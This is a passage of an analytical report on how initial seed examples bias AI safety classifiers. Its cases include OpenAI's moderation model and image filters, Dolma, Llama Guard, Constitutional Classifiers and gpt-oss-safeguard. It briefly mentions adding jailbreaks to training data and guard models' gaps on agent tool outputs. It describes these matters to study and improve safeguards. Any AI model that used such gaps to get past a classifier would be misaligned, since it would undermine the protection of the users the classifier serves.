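| Hassan and Alikhani | No group by design | Picks and errors for each target | Yes, among labelled targets |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Mismatched pictures were rare | Accuracy on each group | Yes |
| Cormack and Grossman | Whatever the first search missed | Recall on each facet | Yes |

The studies by Ein-Dor, Prabhu, Kirk and their respective colleagues are therefore compatible with Silcock and Löwe's hate speech result. But the measure can't explain the findings of Tamkin and colleagues or of Cormack and Grossman, who looked at separate groups and found that later labels reached them.

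Prevalence explains some of the rest. At 5% abuse, the lowest rate Kirk and colleagues tried, 1,000 random picks contain about 50 abusive posts. At the 1.2% left in Silcock and Löwe's pool, the same number of picks contains about 12, so a selection rule has fewer chances to come across a kind of abuse missing from the seed set by accident. Cormack and Grossman cite Lewis and Gale's finding that uncertainty sampling generally works better when the target class is common, and reviewing the highest-scoring examples works better when it is rare. However, Silcock and Löwe's news and hate speech tasks had nearly the same prevalence and opposite results.

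That contrast fits better with how well the classifier can separate the target class from everything else. On the news task, 50–60% of the unlabelled articles that the classifier assigned to the target class belonged there, compared with only about 10% of comments on the hate speech task. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a classifier can learn a missing subgroup from the first few examples if it already separates the target class well, but not otherwise. This explanation also fits the bird results, where the pretrained models already separated the birds' features, and perhaps the failures on tissue slides and satellite images. Silcock and Löwe could not confirm it because they had only two datasets of their own.

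If the explanation is right, a team can check whether uncertainty sampling is risky without knowing what its seed set lacks, by labeling a random sample of the items that its first classifier flags in the pool. If only about one in ten is harmful, the task is more like the hate speech experiment than the news one, and uncertainty sampling is risky.

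## Two production classifiers followed from their seeds through later rounds

Companies rarely publish how they built a safety classifier, so it is hard to check whether experimental results hold for classifiers in real use. OpenAI is a partial exception, having described in unusual detail how it built its 2022 text moderation model, and in less detail how it built the filters that cleaned the training images for DALL·E 2, an image generator from the same year. OpenAI didn't compare different seed sets in either project, so neither tests lock-in. But both accounts describe mistakes that became apparent after the first rounds of training, and some of these probably came from the first examples.

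### The text model's first examples

Markov and colleagues trained the text model to recognise sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also gave separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

Some of the early examples were web pages from Common Crawl that annotators labelled. Others came from academic datasets, including about half of the training comments from a Jigsaw contest. The team struggled to find public datasets for self-harm and graphic violence, so it had GPT-3 write examples.

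The GPT-3 prompts came from templates with randomly chosen details. One prompt asked for a forum post about self-harm, told by a friend and containing some errors. The post had to include the word "camera" and leave out the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier could not simply learn that phrase. The random details made the texts more varied, but only within the options the templates' writers had thought of.

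### What three rounds of labelling added

For later rounds, the team drew a large random sample of the text that customers sent to OpenAI's models, removed personal information and scored the sample with the latest classifier. It then picked texts to label in three ways: at random, from those scoring above a threshold, and from those scoring closest to 0.5. It also weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size to limit how much the largest sources could dominate a batch. A group with 100 times as many texts as another would get only ten times the weight.

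Markov and colleagues don't report how much of each batch was random, and they changed the mixture over time. They did not try rules designed to pick varied examples, because those rules required too much computing.

To test the mixed rule, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round it scored 500,000 production texts, picked about 2,000 to label and retrained the classifier. It then repeated the procedure with random picks only. The last two columns below show the reported shares applied to 6,000 picks.

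| Category | Share of random picks | Share of mixed picks | Ratio | Number in 6,000 random picks | Number in 6,000 mixed picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 | 1,532 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 | 185 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 | 595 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 | 385 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 | 111 |
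| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 | 145 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 | 40 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 | 256 |

The mixed rule found 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling, and the classifier improved more in every category. The seeds still made up half of the training data at the end.

Both runs began with the same kind of public seed data, so the experiment compares selection rules but does not test whether other seeds would have led to a different classifier. The results also have only one category for hateful content, so they don't show whether the 185 or so hateful picks covered many groups or mainly those the public data already covered.

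The team also did not say how it chose the approximately 5,500 production texts on which it measured performance. A random sample of that size would contain about nine hateful texts and two hateful threats, too few for a reliable score. If the team used an earlier classifier to find more of these, the test set would probably contain few examples of whatever that classifier missed.

### Hashtags, black cats and immigrants

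Before releasing new versions, OpenAI's staff tried to make the classifier fail, and found that it gave high hate scores to text containing "#". Markov and colleagues think this probably happened because many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up entirely of tweets, where "#" marks a hashtag. In text sent to a language model, "#" often marks a heading or a comment in code.

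As in the football problem, the symbol was a feature of the examples' source and had nothing to do with hate. The team responded by adjusting the mix of text from academic sources and adding synthetic examples. It reported no test that confirmed the cause or measured how well the fix worked.

Other errors involved words for groups. Early versions classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and the classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I hate black cats!". It could also flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own. For this last error, the team could point to 21 training examples that contained the phrase, all from the HateCheck test suite, and 17 of them were hateful.

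To weaken these associations, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with a social group or an object. The sentence counted as hateful when its subject was Latinos and safe when it was a black blanket. The classifier therefore could not label both correctly by relying on "selfish" or "black" alone.

The repair differs from that of Dixon and colleagues, who added harmless passages that mentioned the groups themselves. The safe sentences in OpenAI's examples are about objects. If the whole set followed that pattern, "Latino" would appear only in hateful template sentences, which could strengthen the word's false association with hate. The team acknowledged that it had not eliminated the bias. The classifier could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her".

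The team also searched for false associations with a program that deleted words from training examples for as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the text that mattered most to the score. About 97% of these fragments seemed to be genuinely unsafe, and the rest included punctuation marks and long passages that the classifier had apparently memorised.

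The 97% may be too high. The team estimated it by checking the fragments against other companies' moderation services and keyword lists, which can make the same mistakes with identity terms. The method also starts from text that the classifier scores as harmful, so it can't find kinds of harm that the classifier misses.

OpenAI's checks on its annotators had a similar weakness. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. A harmful text that annotators had marked as safe and the classifier scored low would be in neither group. The annotators and the classifier could easily both miss an unfamiliar kind of self-harm, since the early examples trained both.

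Another check could sometimes catch such a text. The team split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and scored the other half with it. They flagged texts where the score disagreed with the label, audited a sample, and relabelled all the flagged texts if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong. But if annotators had made the same mistake throughout the data, both classifiers would probably have learned it.

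### How much the later data helped

The team compared versions of the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarises performance without choosing one. A common way to calculate it is

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful items and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th harmful item when all items are ranked by score. Suppose a collection has three harmful items, and they rank first, third and sixth. Precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the AUPRC is about 0.72.

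AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the prevalence of harmful examples in the test set for a random one. When harm is rare, a low AUPRC can therefore still be much better than guessing. Scores from test sets with different prevalence are not directly comparable.

The table shows results on the production test set as the team added data. The first version used about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and labelled web pages.

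| Category | Public data only | 69,000 synthetic examples added | 60,000 production texts also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
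| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the score for hateful content by 0.134, and the production texts raised it by another 0.292. Markov and colleagues credit the first gain to the paired templates. The score for graphic violence fell, but scores for sexual content involving minors also rose, so the 69,000 examples may have included more than insults about groups and objects.

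The production texts made up only 27% of the final data but produced the largest gain in every category except sexual content involving minors. The self-harm classifier improved greatly, even though public and synthetic data had left it of little use. But a higher overall score for hateful content does not show that false alarms on "gay" became rarer or that the classifier stopped missing hate speech against particular groups.

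### Did the academic data do harm?

Markov and colleagues warn that academic data can help start a classifier but may make it worse once a team has enough well-labelled examples of its own. One reason they give is that academic datasets use different definitions. Jigsaw's label "toxic", for instance, has no exact counterpart among OpenAI's categories. The other is that OpenAI's traffic was usually longer than the academic texts and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

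The warning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes an ablation, which here would mean retraining the classifier without the academic data. Every version in the table above contains the same public data, so we can't tell from the table whether that data was helping or hurting by the end. The only relevant detail in the appendix is that the team used about half of Jigsaw's data to get started. The false alarms on "#" are the most specific sign of harm.

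Another experiment offers indirect evidence. The team tried to reduce the mismatch by adding a part to the classifier that measured the distance between its embeddings of public text and production text. Training then pushed the two sets of embeddings closer together, using 100,000 unlabelled production texts.

When the team had only public labels, this raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 and for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.491. After the team added labelled production texts, the method barely changed the self-harm score and lowered the hateful content score from 0.843 to 0.818. The researchers suspect that no single set of embeddings suited both kinds of text. That fits their warning, but the experiment kept the public examples in the data, so it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

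### Later versions of the text model

Outside tests in 2024 give some idea of how the model performed two years later. Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's service flagged about 41% of harmless posts in HateXplain and missed 53% of the hate speech in a dataset of posts that mostly express stereotypes without slurs. On Civil Comments, it ranked comments about LGBTQ and black people less accurately than those about the other six groups tested, which fits the problems with "gay" and "black" that OpenAI had reported. But on HateXplain it did best on posts about LGBTQ people, so the pattern depends on the test data. A smaller audit, *Watching the Watchers* (2024), found the strongest bias against LGBTQ content in every service and sample it examined.

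OpenAI replaced the model in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model improved on the previous one in 98% of the 40 languages tested internally. Only about 5% of the 2022 model's training examples were not in English, so the improvement probably addressed a real weakness. The announcement does not describe the new model's training examples or report error rates for different groups.

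OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a similar loop of production data, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples, and acknowledges that the model may still be biased. It repeats the 2022 figures of 0.417 and 0.551 as evidence that the repair works, but those come from an earlier model. It gives an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate, apparently on the public test set that OpenAI released in 2022, where the older model scored 0.797. The score for violence rose from 0.737 to 0.875. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI has changed its categories since 2022. OpenAI's current guide for developers still recommends this model.

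Even OpenAI's internal policy-reading model relies on smaller classifiers to select some of the content it checks, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

### How the image filters began

For the DALL·E 2 filters, OpenAI reused a method it had developed for GLIDE, an earlier image generator. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how the team filtered images of people, violent objects and hate symbols out of the training data, using a different kind of seed set for each.

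People are common in photographs, so the team labelled several thousand random images. For violence, it used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to search the images for words such as "weapon" and "violence", which produced a few hundred positive and negative examples. The team trained a simple classifier on these examples, labelled more images near its decision boundary and repeated the process several times.

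It set the threshold to miss fewer than 1% of violent images, and found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. The second result is weaker evidence than the batch size suggests, because if 1% of the batch was violent, the test covered only about ten violent images.

The search for hate symbols found very few, so the team used a web search engine to collect pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag, two symbols common in America, and trained a classifier on those. Later rounds added negative examples near the decision boundary but no new positive ones. The team expected the classifier to have a strong American and Western bias and thought that other hate symbols had probably stayed in the data.

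This is close to lock-in, since every positive example still showed one of the two original symbols. The team could not tell how many others remained, because it measured the miss rate on images of the same two symbols. The later rounds may have found nothing partly because the image sources had already removed much of this material.

### Searching for missed images

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out sexual and violent images, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. It then used separate methods to correct false alarms and misses.

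To correct false alarms, annotators labelled images that the current classifier flagged. The team set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all known positive images, so most flagged images were harmless. This also spared annotators from seeing too many disturbing pictures. OpenAI noted that the method could not find harmful images the classifier missed.

To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and noted which positive images the versions tended to misclassify when those images were left out of training. It then searched hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of these difficult positives, and annotators labelled the results.

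If the classifier often missed violent scenes in dim light, for example, the team could use one such image in the labelled set to find many more. But the search was unlikely to find kinds of violence that looked unlike every image already labelled harmful.

### Fewer women in the training data

The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not break OpenAI's rules. They also removed images of women more often than images of men. OpenAI compared the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%.

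The effect showed up in generated images when OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two possible causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised ways more often, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. Or the classifier may have been biased by how the team built it or defined the category. Poorly chosen seeds could have contributed to such a bias, but OpenAI did not test for it. Having people label random samples of the removed images of women and men would help show how many removals were mistakes.

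The repair left the filter unchanged and gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a filter removes 75% of dog photos and 50% of cat photos from an evenly split collection, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting every dog photo twice restores the balance. OpenAI calculated the weights with a second classifier, trained to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection:

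$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The team used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned to copy the filter's decisions instead of recognising the broad kinds of image that had become scarcer.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values. Reweighting can make up for lost images of women in general, but it cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, such as photographs of breastfeeding if the filter mistook all of them for sexual content.

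### DALL·E 3's narrower filters

For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular types, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women. OpenAI again said that the old filter might have learned a bias during training, but gave no figures to separate this from bias in the images.

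Early testers of DALL·E 3 got mostly white, young and female people when their prompts did not specify race, age or gender. The skew toward women is the opposite of the "ceo" result, although OpenAI did not say how much the looser filters contributed to it.

DALL·E 3 also had a new classifier to check finished images for nudity and sexual content. The team first labelled an image unsafe if a text moderation service flagged its prompt, but flagged prompts often produced harmless images. The classifier's first version caught only one of 64 difficult test images, many of which had only a small offensive area.

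Better training settings raised this to seven. The team then relabelled the training images using scores from a Microsoft image service, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose the threshold. With the new labels the classifier caught 24, and with more relabelled data it caught 31.

Relabelling could not supply images with small offensive areas, so the team made some by covering a fifth of a harmless image with part of a sexual one. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless ones in the same way, so that the classifier could not treat the pasted edges as a sign of harm. Adding these images raised the number caught to 41, and checking three crops of each test image instead of one raised it to 50.

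## How old seeds reach new classifiers through reused data and model-written examples

OpenAI's 2022 text classifier started partly from comments that Jigsaw had collected for a contest and partly from examples that GPT-3 wrote. Other people had already chosen which comments to label and which text GPT-3 would learn from. A seed set can therefore affect new classifiers in three ways, long after its own classifier has gone out of use.

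| What the new team reuses | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| A labelled dataset | The original choice of where to look, and usually the original labels |
| An old classifier, whose scores become labels | The old classifier's false alarms and misses |
| A language model that writes or labels examples | Associations from the model's training text, which older classifiers may have filtered |

### From Wikipedia comments to Dolma

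Dolma is an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its OLMo language models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) removed toxic text from the corpus by training two small FastText classifiers on the comments from Jigsaw's first Kaggle contest, running them on sentences from Common Crawl, and deleting every sentence that scored above a threshold.

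Jigsaw's comments could have any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. For a "hate" detector, the Dolma team counted a comment as harmful if it had any of these labels, unless "obscene" was the only one. A comment that was merely rude could therefore count as hate. For an "NSFW" detector, the team counted only comments labeled obscene as harmful. They note that this detector detects toxic text on sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general.

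When one team fixes a classifier, other teams that use the same data don't automatically get the fix. Dixon and colleagues had weakened the link between "gay" and toxicity in Jigsaw's own classifier by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles. The Dolma team mention no such additions to the comments from Jigsaw's contests. Detoxify, a popular open toxicity classifier, was also trained on data from these contests. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its documentation includes a warning about bias against already vulnerable minority groups.

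Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds. At 0.4, the filters removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1–34.9%. Small language models generally did better on standard tests after the stricter filtering, but the team chose 0.4 to keep enough text. Those tests cover skills such as reading comprehension and science questions, and don't measure whose sentences the filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who did measure this, included Dolma's FastText classifier in their comparison and found that it removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate of mentions of Western men.

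The Dolma team also checked the classifier for dialect bias by running it on Reddit comments from forums about particular places, grouped by country. The share marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two places, which the team took as a sign of little or no bias. But the check compared countries, so it combined African American English (AAE) with other English in American forums. A gap of under five points can also be large in relative terms, since rates of 4% and 8% would pass.

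Dolma also includes the C4 corpus and inherited some of its gaps. C4's blocklist had already removed a large share of the pages linked to Black Americans, and the filters the Dolma team ran over C4 could only remove more. The rest of Dolma's web text comes from crawls made between 2020 and 2023, and the team did not apply C4's blocklist to those.

### Perspective's scores as labels

Researchers have often used Perspective's scores in place of human labels. In their review of the service, Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers label texts with Perspective, train a model on those labels, and then use Perspective to evaluate the model. If Perspective gives a harmless AAE post a high score, the evaluation counts a new classifier as correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for avoiding it.

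Researchers turned scores into labels by picking a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting it. The same text could also get a different label later, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%.

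Perspective's errors also varied by language. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A team that trained a Hindi classifier on such scores would teach it to treat the insult as harmless.

Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

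Perspective's labels will remain in existing datasets after the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have also published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They intend these scores as a fixed reference for comparison with past results, and recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. A team could still train on the archived scores, but nobody will be able to check them against the service once it closes.

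### From red-team prompts to Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first guard models, in December 2023. Its training data began with conversations Anthropic had published in 2022, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a language model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Meta's team kept only the first prompt of each conversation. A Llama model wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house experts labelled the prompts and replies under their own categories.

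The labels and replies were therefore new, but the choice of prompts was not. The 13,997 prompts were spread very unevenly:

| Category | Prompts | Share of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 58% |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 26% |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 8% |
| Sexual content | 283 | 4% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 1% |
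| Safe | 7,228 | |

Meta's team trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. A random split would leave about 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing, so each miss would lower measured recall by more than four percentage points. The test prompts also came from the same conversations as the training prompts. If people in those conversations never asked about some form of self-harm, the test could not show whether Llama Guard missed it, however carefully Meta's experts had labelled the prompts.

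Meta published Llama Guard's weights and encouraged others to adapt them. A team that fine-tunes the model builds on what the model learned from the 2022 prompts, even if the team never sees those prompts.

Later guard models share at least one gap with it. *AgentRedBench* (2026) points out that the training data for Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldLM and GuardAgent was chat-style and did not include the text that software tools return to an AI agent. If a team uses one of these guards to protect an agent that reads emails and web pages, the guard has to classify a kind of text that was missing from its training. The shared gap does not mean that all four were trained on Anthropic's prompts.

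### Language models as annotators

Many teams now use a language model to label data, as was done for HarmFormer and in *Safety Pretraining*. The labelling model has usually been trained on filtered text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that filters which over-flag AAE and writing by LGBTQ people leave language models worse at understanding those communities. Haq and Saldías report that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

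*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested, from nine organisations, rated text in African American English less favourably than text in standard American English. Filtering may have caused this bias, but the models could also have learned it from prejudice in the text that the filters kept. Either way, a team probably could not avoid the bias by switching to another current model.

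Teams usually check a model's labels by comparing a small sample with human labels, but the study concludes that this is unlikely to reveal the bias. An auditor would easily notice a model rating "Lakisha" as less hireable than "Emily" on otherwise identical text, but a lower rating caused by dialect is harder to spot. The sample may also contain no AAE at all. Even at 0.18%, the highest share Haq and Saldías report, 500 random documents would include about one in AAE on average and would have a 41% chance of including none.

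More reassuringly, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that under-representing the views of particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data. The model, the prompt and how much human annotators disagreed were much better predictors of whether a model agreed with people.

Both findings can be true, because Brown and colleagues tested whose judgments the labels matched, while the comparison of 19 models varied how the author wrote. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they found AAE posts. A model could therefore match both groups' judgments equally well and still overrate the harm in AAE.

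The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports that biases in model-written labels point in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. Such biases are more damaging than random errors, which partly cancel out in training, because a classifier can learn a consistent error as if it were part of the definition of harm. The survey recommends measuring false positives and false negatives separately and, where relevant, checking for demographic and ideological bias.

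Few studies trace a bias from the labelling model into the classifier trained on its labels. HarmFormer is a partial example, since the two kinds of harm it recognised least well were also the two that its labelling prompt missed most often. However, that comparison is between kinds of harm and does not measure bias against groups or dialects.

### Examples written from rules

A team can also start from a written policy and have a language model produce the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The policy, called a constitution, lists both restricted and permitted content. For example, a constitution about chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals and permits explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

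The team generated the data in these steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, wrote queries covering the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to each query.
3. Another prompted model removed any queries and replies that had turned into refusals.
4. The team varied the remaining text by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the instructions around it and adding jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

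They also added a large pool of harmless examples, collected from outside contractors instead of from users, to reduce false alarms.

This approach avoids some of the faults of keyword searches. The team doesn't have to guess which words harmful text contains, and the permitted categories supply harmless examples on related subjects. If the team finds that a category is missing, it can add a rule and generate more examples.

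*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open guard model, defines harmless content more precisely. Each part of its constitution also lists legitimate contexts, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. The pipeline uses these contexts to build harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. It also divides broad harms into narrow subcategories so that rare kinds get their own examples. HaloGuard's developers finalize the constitution before generating any data, so a kind of harm they did not think of may have no examples.

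Even a complete constitution leaves the wording of examples to the generating model. A rule can require threats against a religious minority, but if the model writes most of them in standard English, the classifier will train on few in African American English. None of the variations that Sharma and colleagues name targets English dialects, although paraphrasing might produce some. The model may also rely on stereotypes when it writes harmless text about a group.

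### Anthropic's pretraining filter

Anthropic's 2025 filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons developed from this method. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier and chose a small model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless data. They refer readers to Constitutional Classifiers for the details.

Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents described in the first section. The ordinary version wrote the harmless ones, and a version without the training to refuse wrote the harmful ones from questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The classifier that scored best on these documents was also based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was judging text written by the same model or a closely related version. Any difference in style between the two versions that wrote the documents could also have made the harmful ones easier to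 tell from the harmless ones.

The team then used WMDP again to measure how much hazardous knowledge the filter had removed. If WMDP leaves out a dangerous topic, neither test would show that the filter misses it. The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the target, but this check can reveal only false alarms.

They did try an independent way to find misses, a list of names associated with these weapons. Flagging documents by the list as well as by the classifier did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the harmful documents containing those names.

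The mismatch between test documents and real ones may not be the only reason the filter stopped working with the large prompted model as a second check. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be harder to define in a prompt than to teach with labelled examples. If so, a written policy cannot fully replace a good seed set.

### The nuclear classifier

Real examples are even harder to obtain for nuclear weapons, because governments classify much of the information and companies have to protect users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude models, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the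 intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. From these figures one can work out the share of test prompts that were harmful, $p$. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt,

$$1-0.962=(1-0.948)\,p,\qquad p\approx 0.73$$

About three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas harmful conversations are rare in real use. The test therefore gives better evidence about misses than about false positives. If there were 400 prompts, about 108 were harmless, and finding no false positives among them is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 270 of every 10,000 harmless conversations.

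The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A later step, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. Anthropic says real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. The synthetic prompts may have contained too little ordinary talk about the news, much as Waseem and Hovy's tweets contained too little ordinary talk about football.

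The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers wrote deliberately worrying prompts, which may resemble the synthetic ones more than real misuse attempts would.

The Axios article *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic also trained the classifier on synthetic prompts, but Anthropic describes those prompts only as test cases. If Axios is right, the training and test prompts may have had the same gaps.

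### Classifiers that read the policy

Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy as they classify, so an operator can change the definition of harm without collecting a new seed set. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier.

People still had to choose examples to train the model. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts'. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the texts for this training. The examples taught the model to apply policies in general, so a gap in them is less likely to leave a gap in any one definition of harm. But if the experts shared a mistaken view of AAE, the model could repeat the mistake when applying any policy.

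In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time, the general model OpenAI built it from 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher, because a mistake on any policy makes the whole text count as wrong. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

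OpenAI's published check for bias used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, up from 87% for its base model. But BBQ tests how a model answers questions about people, so a model could do well on it and still mislabel harmless AAE posts.

The model also outputs its reasoning, which can help a reviewer find such mistakes, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that does not reflect the policy. Adding a rule to the policy may not correct the mistakes, as Chance and Chang found when they instructed ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs.

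Hartmann and colleagues also note that when a guard model takes its definition of harm from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harm, and people rarely keep careful records of prompt versions. Two teams could use the same model and get labels that are not comparable.

Teams can also end up relying on fixed seed sets again because policy-reading models are slow and expensive. A team may use such a model to label examples for a smaller classifier, and any mistakes in those labels stay in the training data until somebody corrects them. The small classifiers that choose texts for Safety Reasoner also learned from examples. If those examples lacked some kind of self-harm and the classifiers give it low scores, texts about it won't reach Safety Reasoner to be checked against the policy.

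## Detecting and repairing what the seed set left out

Suppose a team collects its harmful examples with a keyword list and sets aside a tenth of them for testing. Every harmful test example then contains a listed keyword, so a classifier that misses all harmful content without one can still get a perfect score. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) describe this problem in classifiers that keep advertisements away from pages with hate speech or pornography. They found rare pages by filtering for certain phrases, which skewed both the training and test data.

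A random test set would avoid the problem but contain very few harmful examples. For *HateDay*, three people labelled each of 20,000 random tweets from Kenya and found only 31 hateful ones.

### Testing on data from another source

The easiest check is to test the classifier on a dataset that somebody else collected in a different way. Wiegand and colleagues did this with the Waseem and Hovy data, and F1 fell from 80.5 to between 53 and 62. If no other dataset fits the team's definition of harm, Wiegand and colleagues suggest listing the words most strongly tied to each label and looking for ones unrelated to abuse. That can reveal a false association, but not a kind of harm that is absent from the data.

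Two datasets can also share a gap. *HateDay* reports that public hate speech classifiers had an average precision (another name for AUPRC) of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Much of that drop occurs because hate speech is rare on Twitter, so the hate speech that the classifiers missed is more informative. Political hate was overrepresented among these misses in 10 of the 12 languages and countries tested, and in two thirds of them it was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets.

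Classifiers performed better when the targets covered by academic datasets more closely matched those of real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. There were only twelve data points, but the result suggests that more data of the same kind would not have closed the performance gap.

### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability with short examples written for the purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests for *HateCheck*, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. At least four of five annotators agreed with the label of each of the 3,728 examples.

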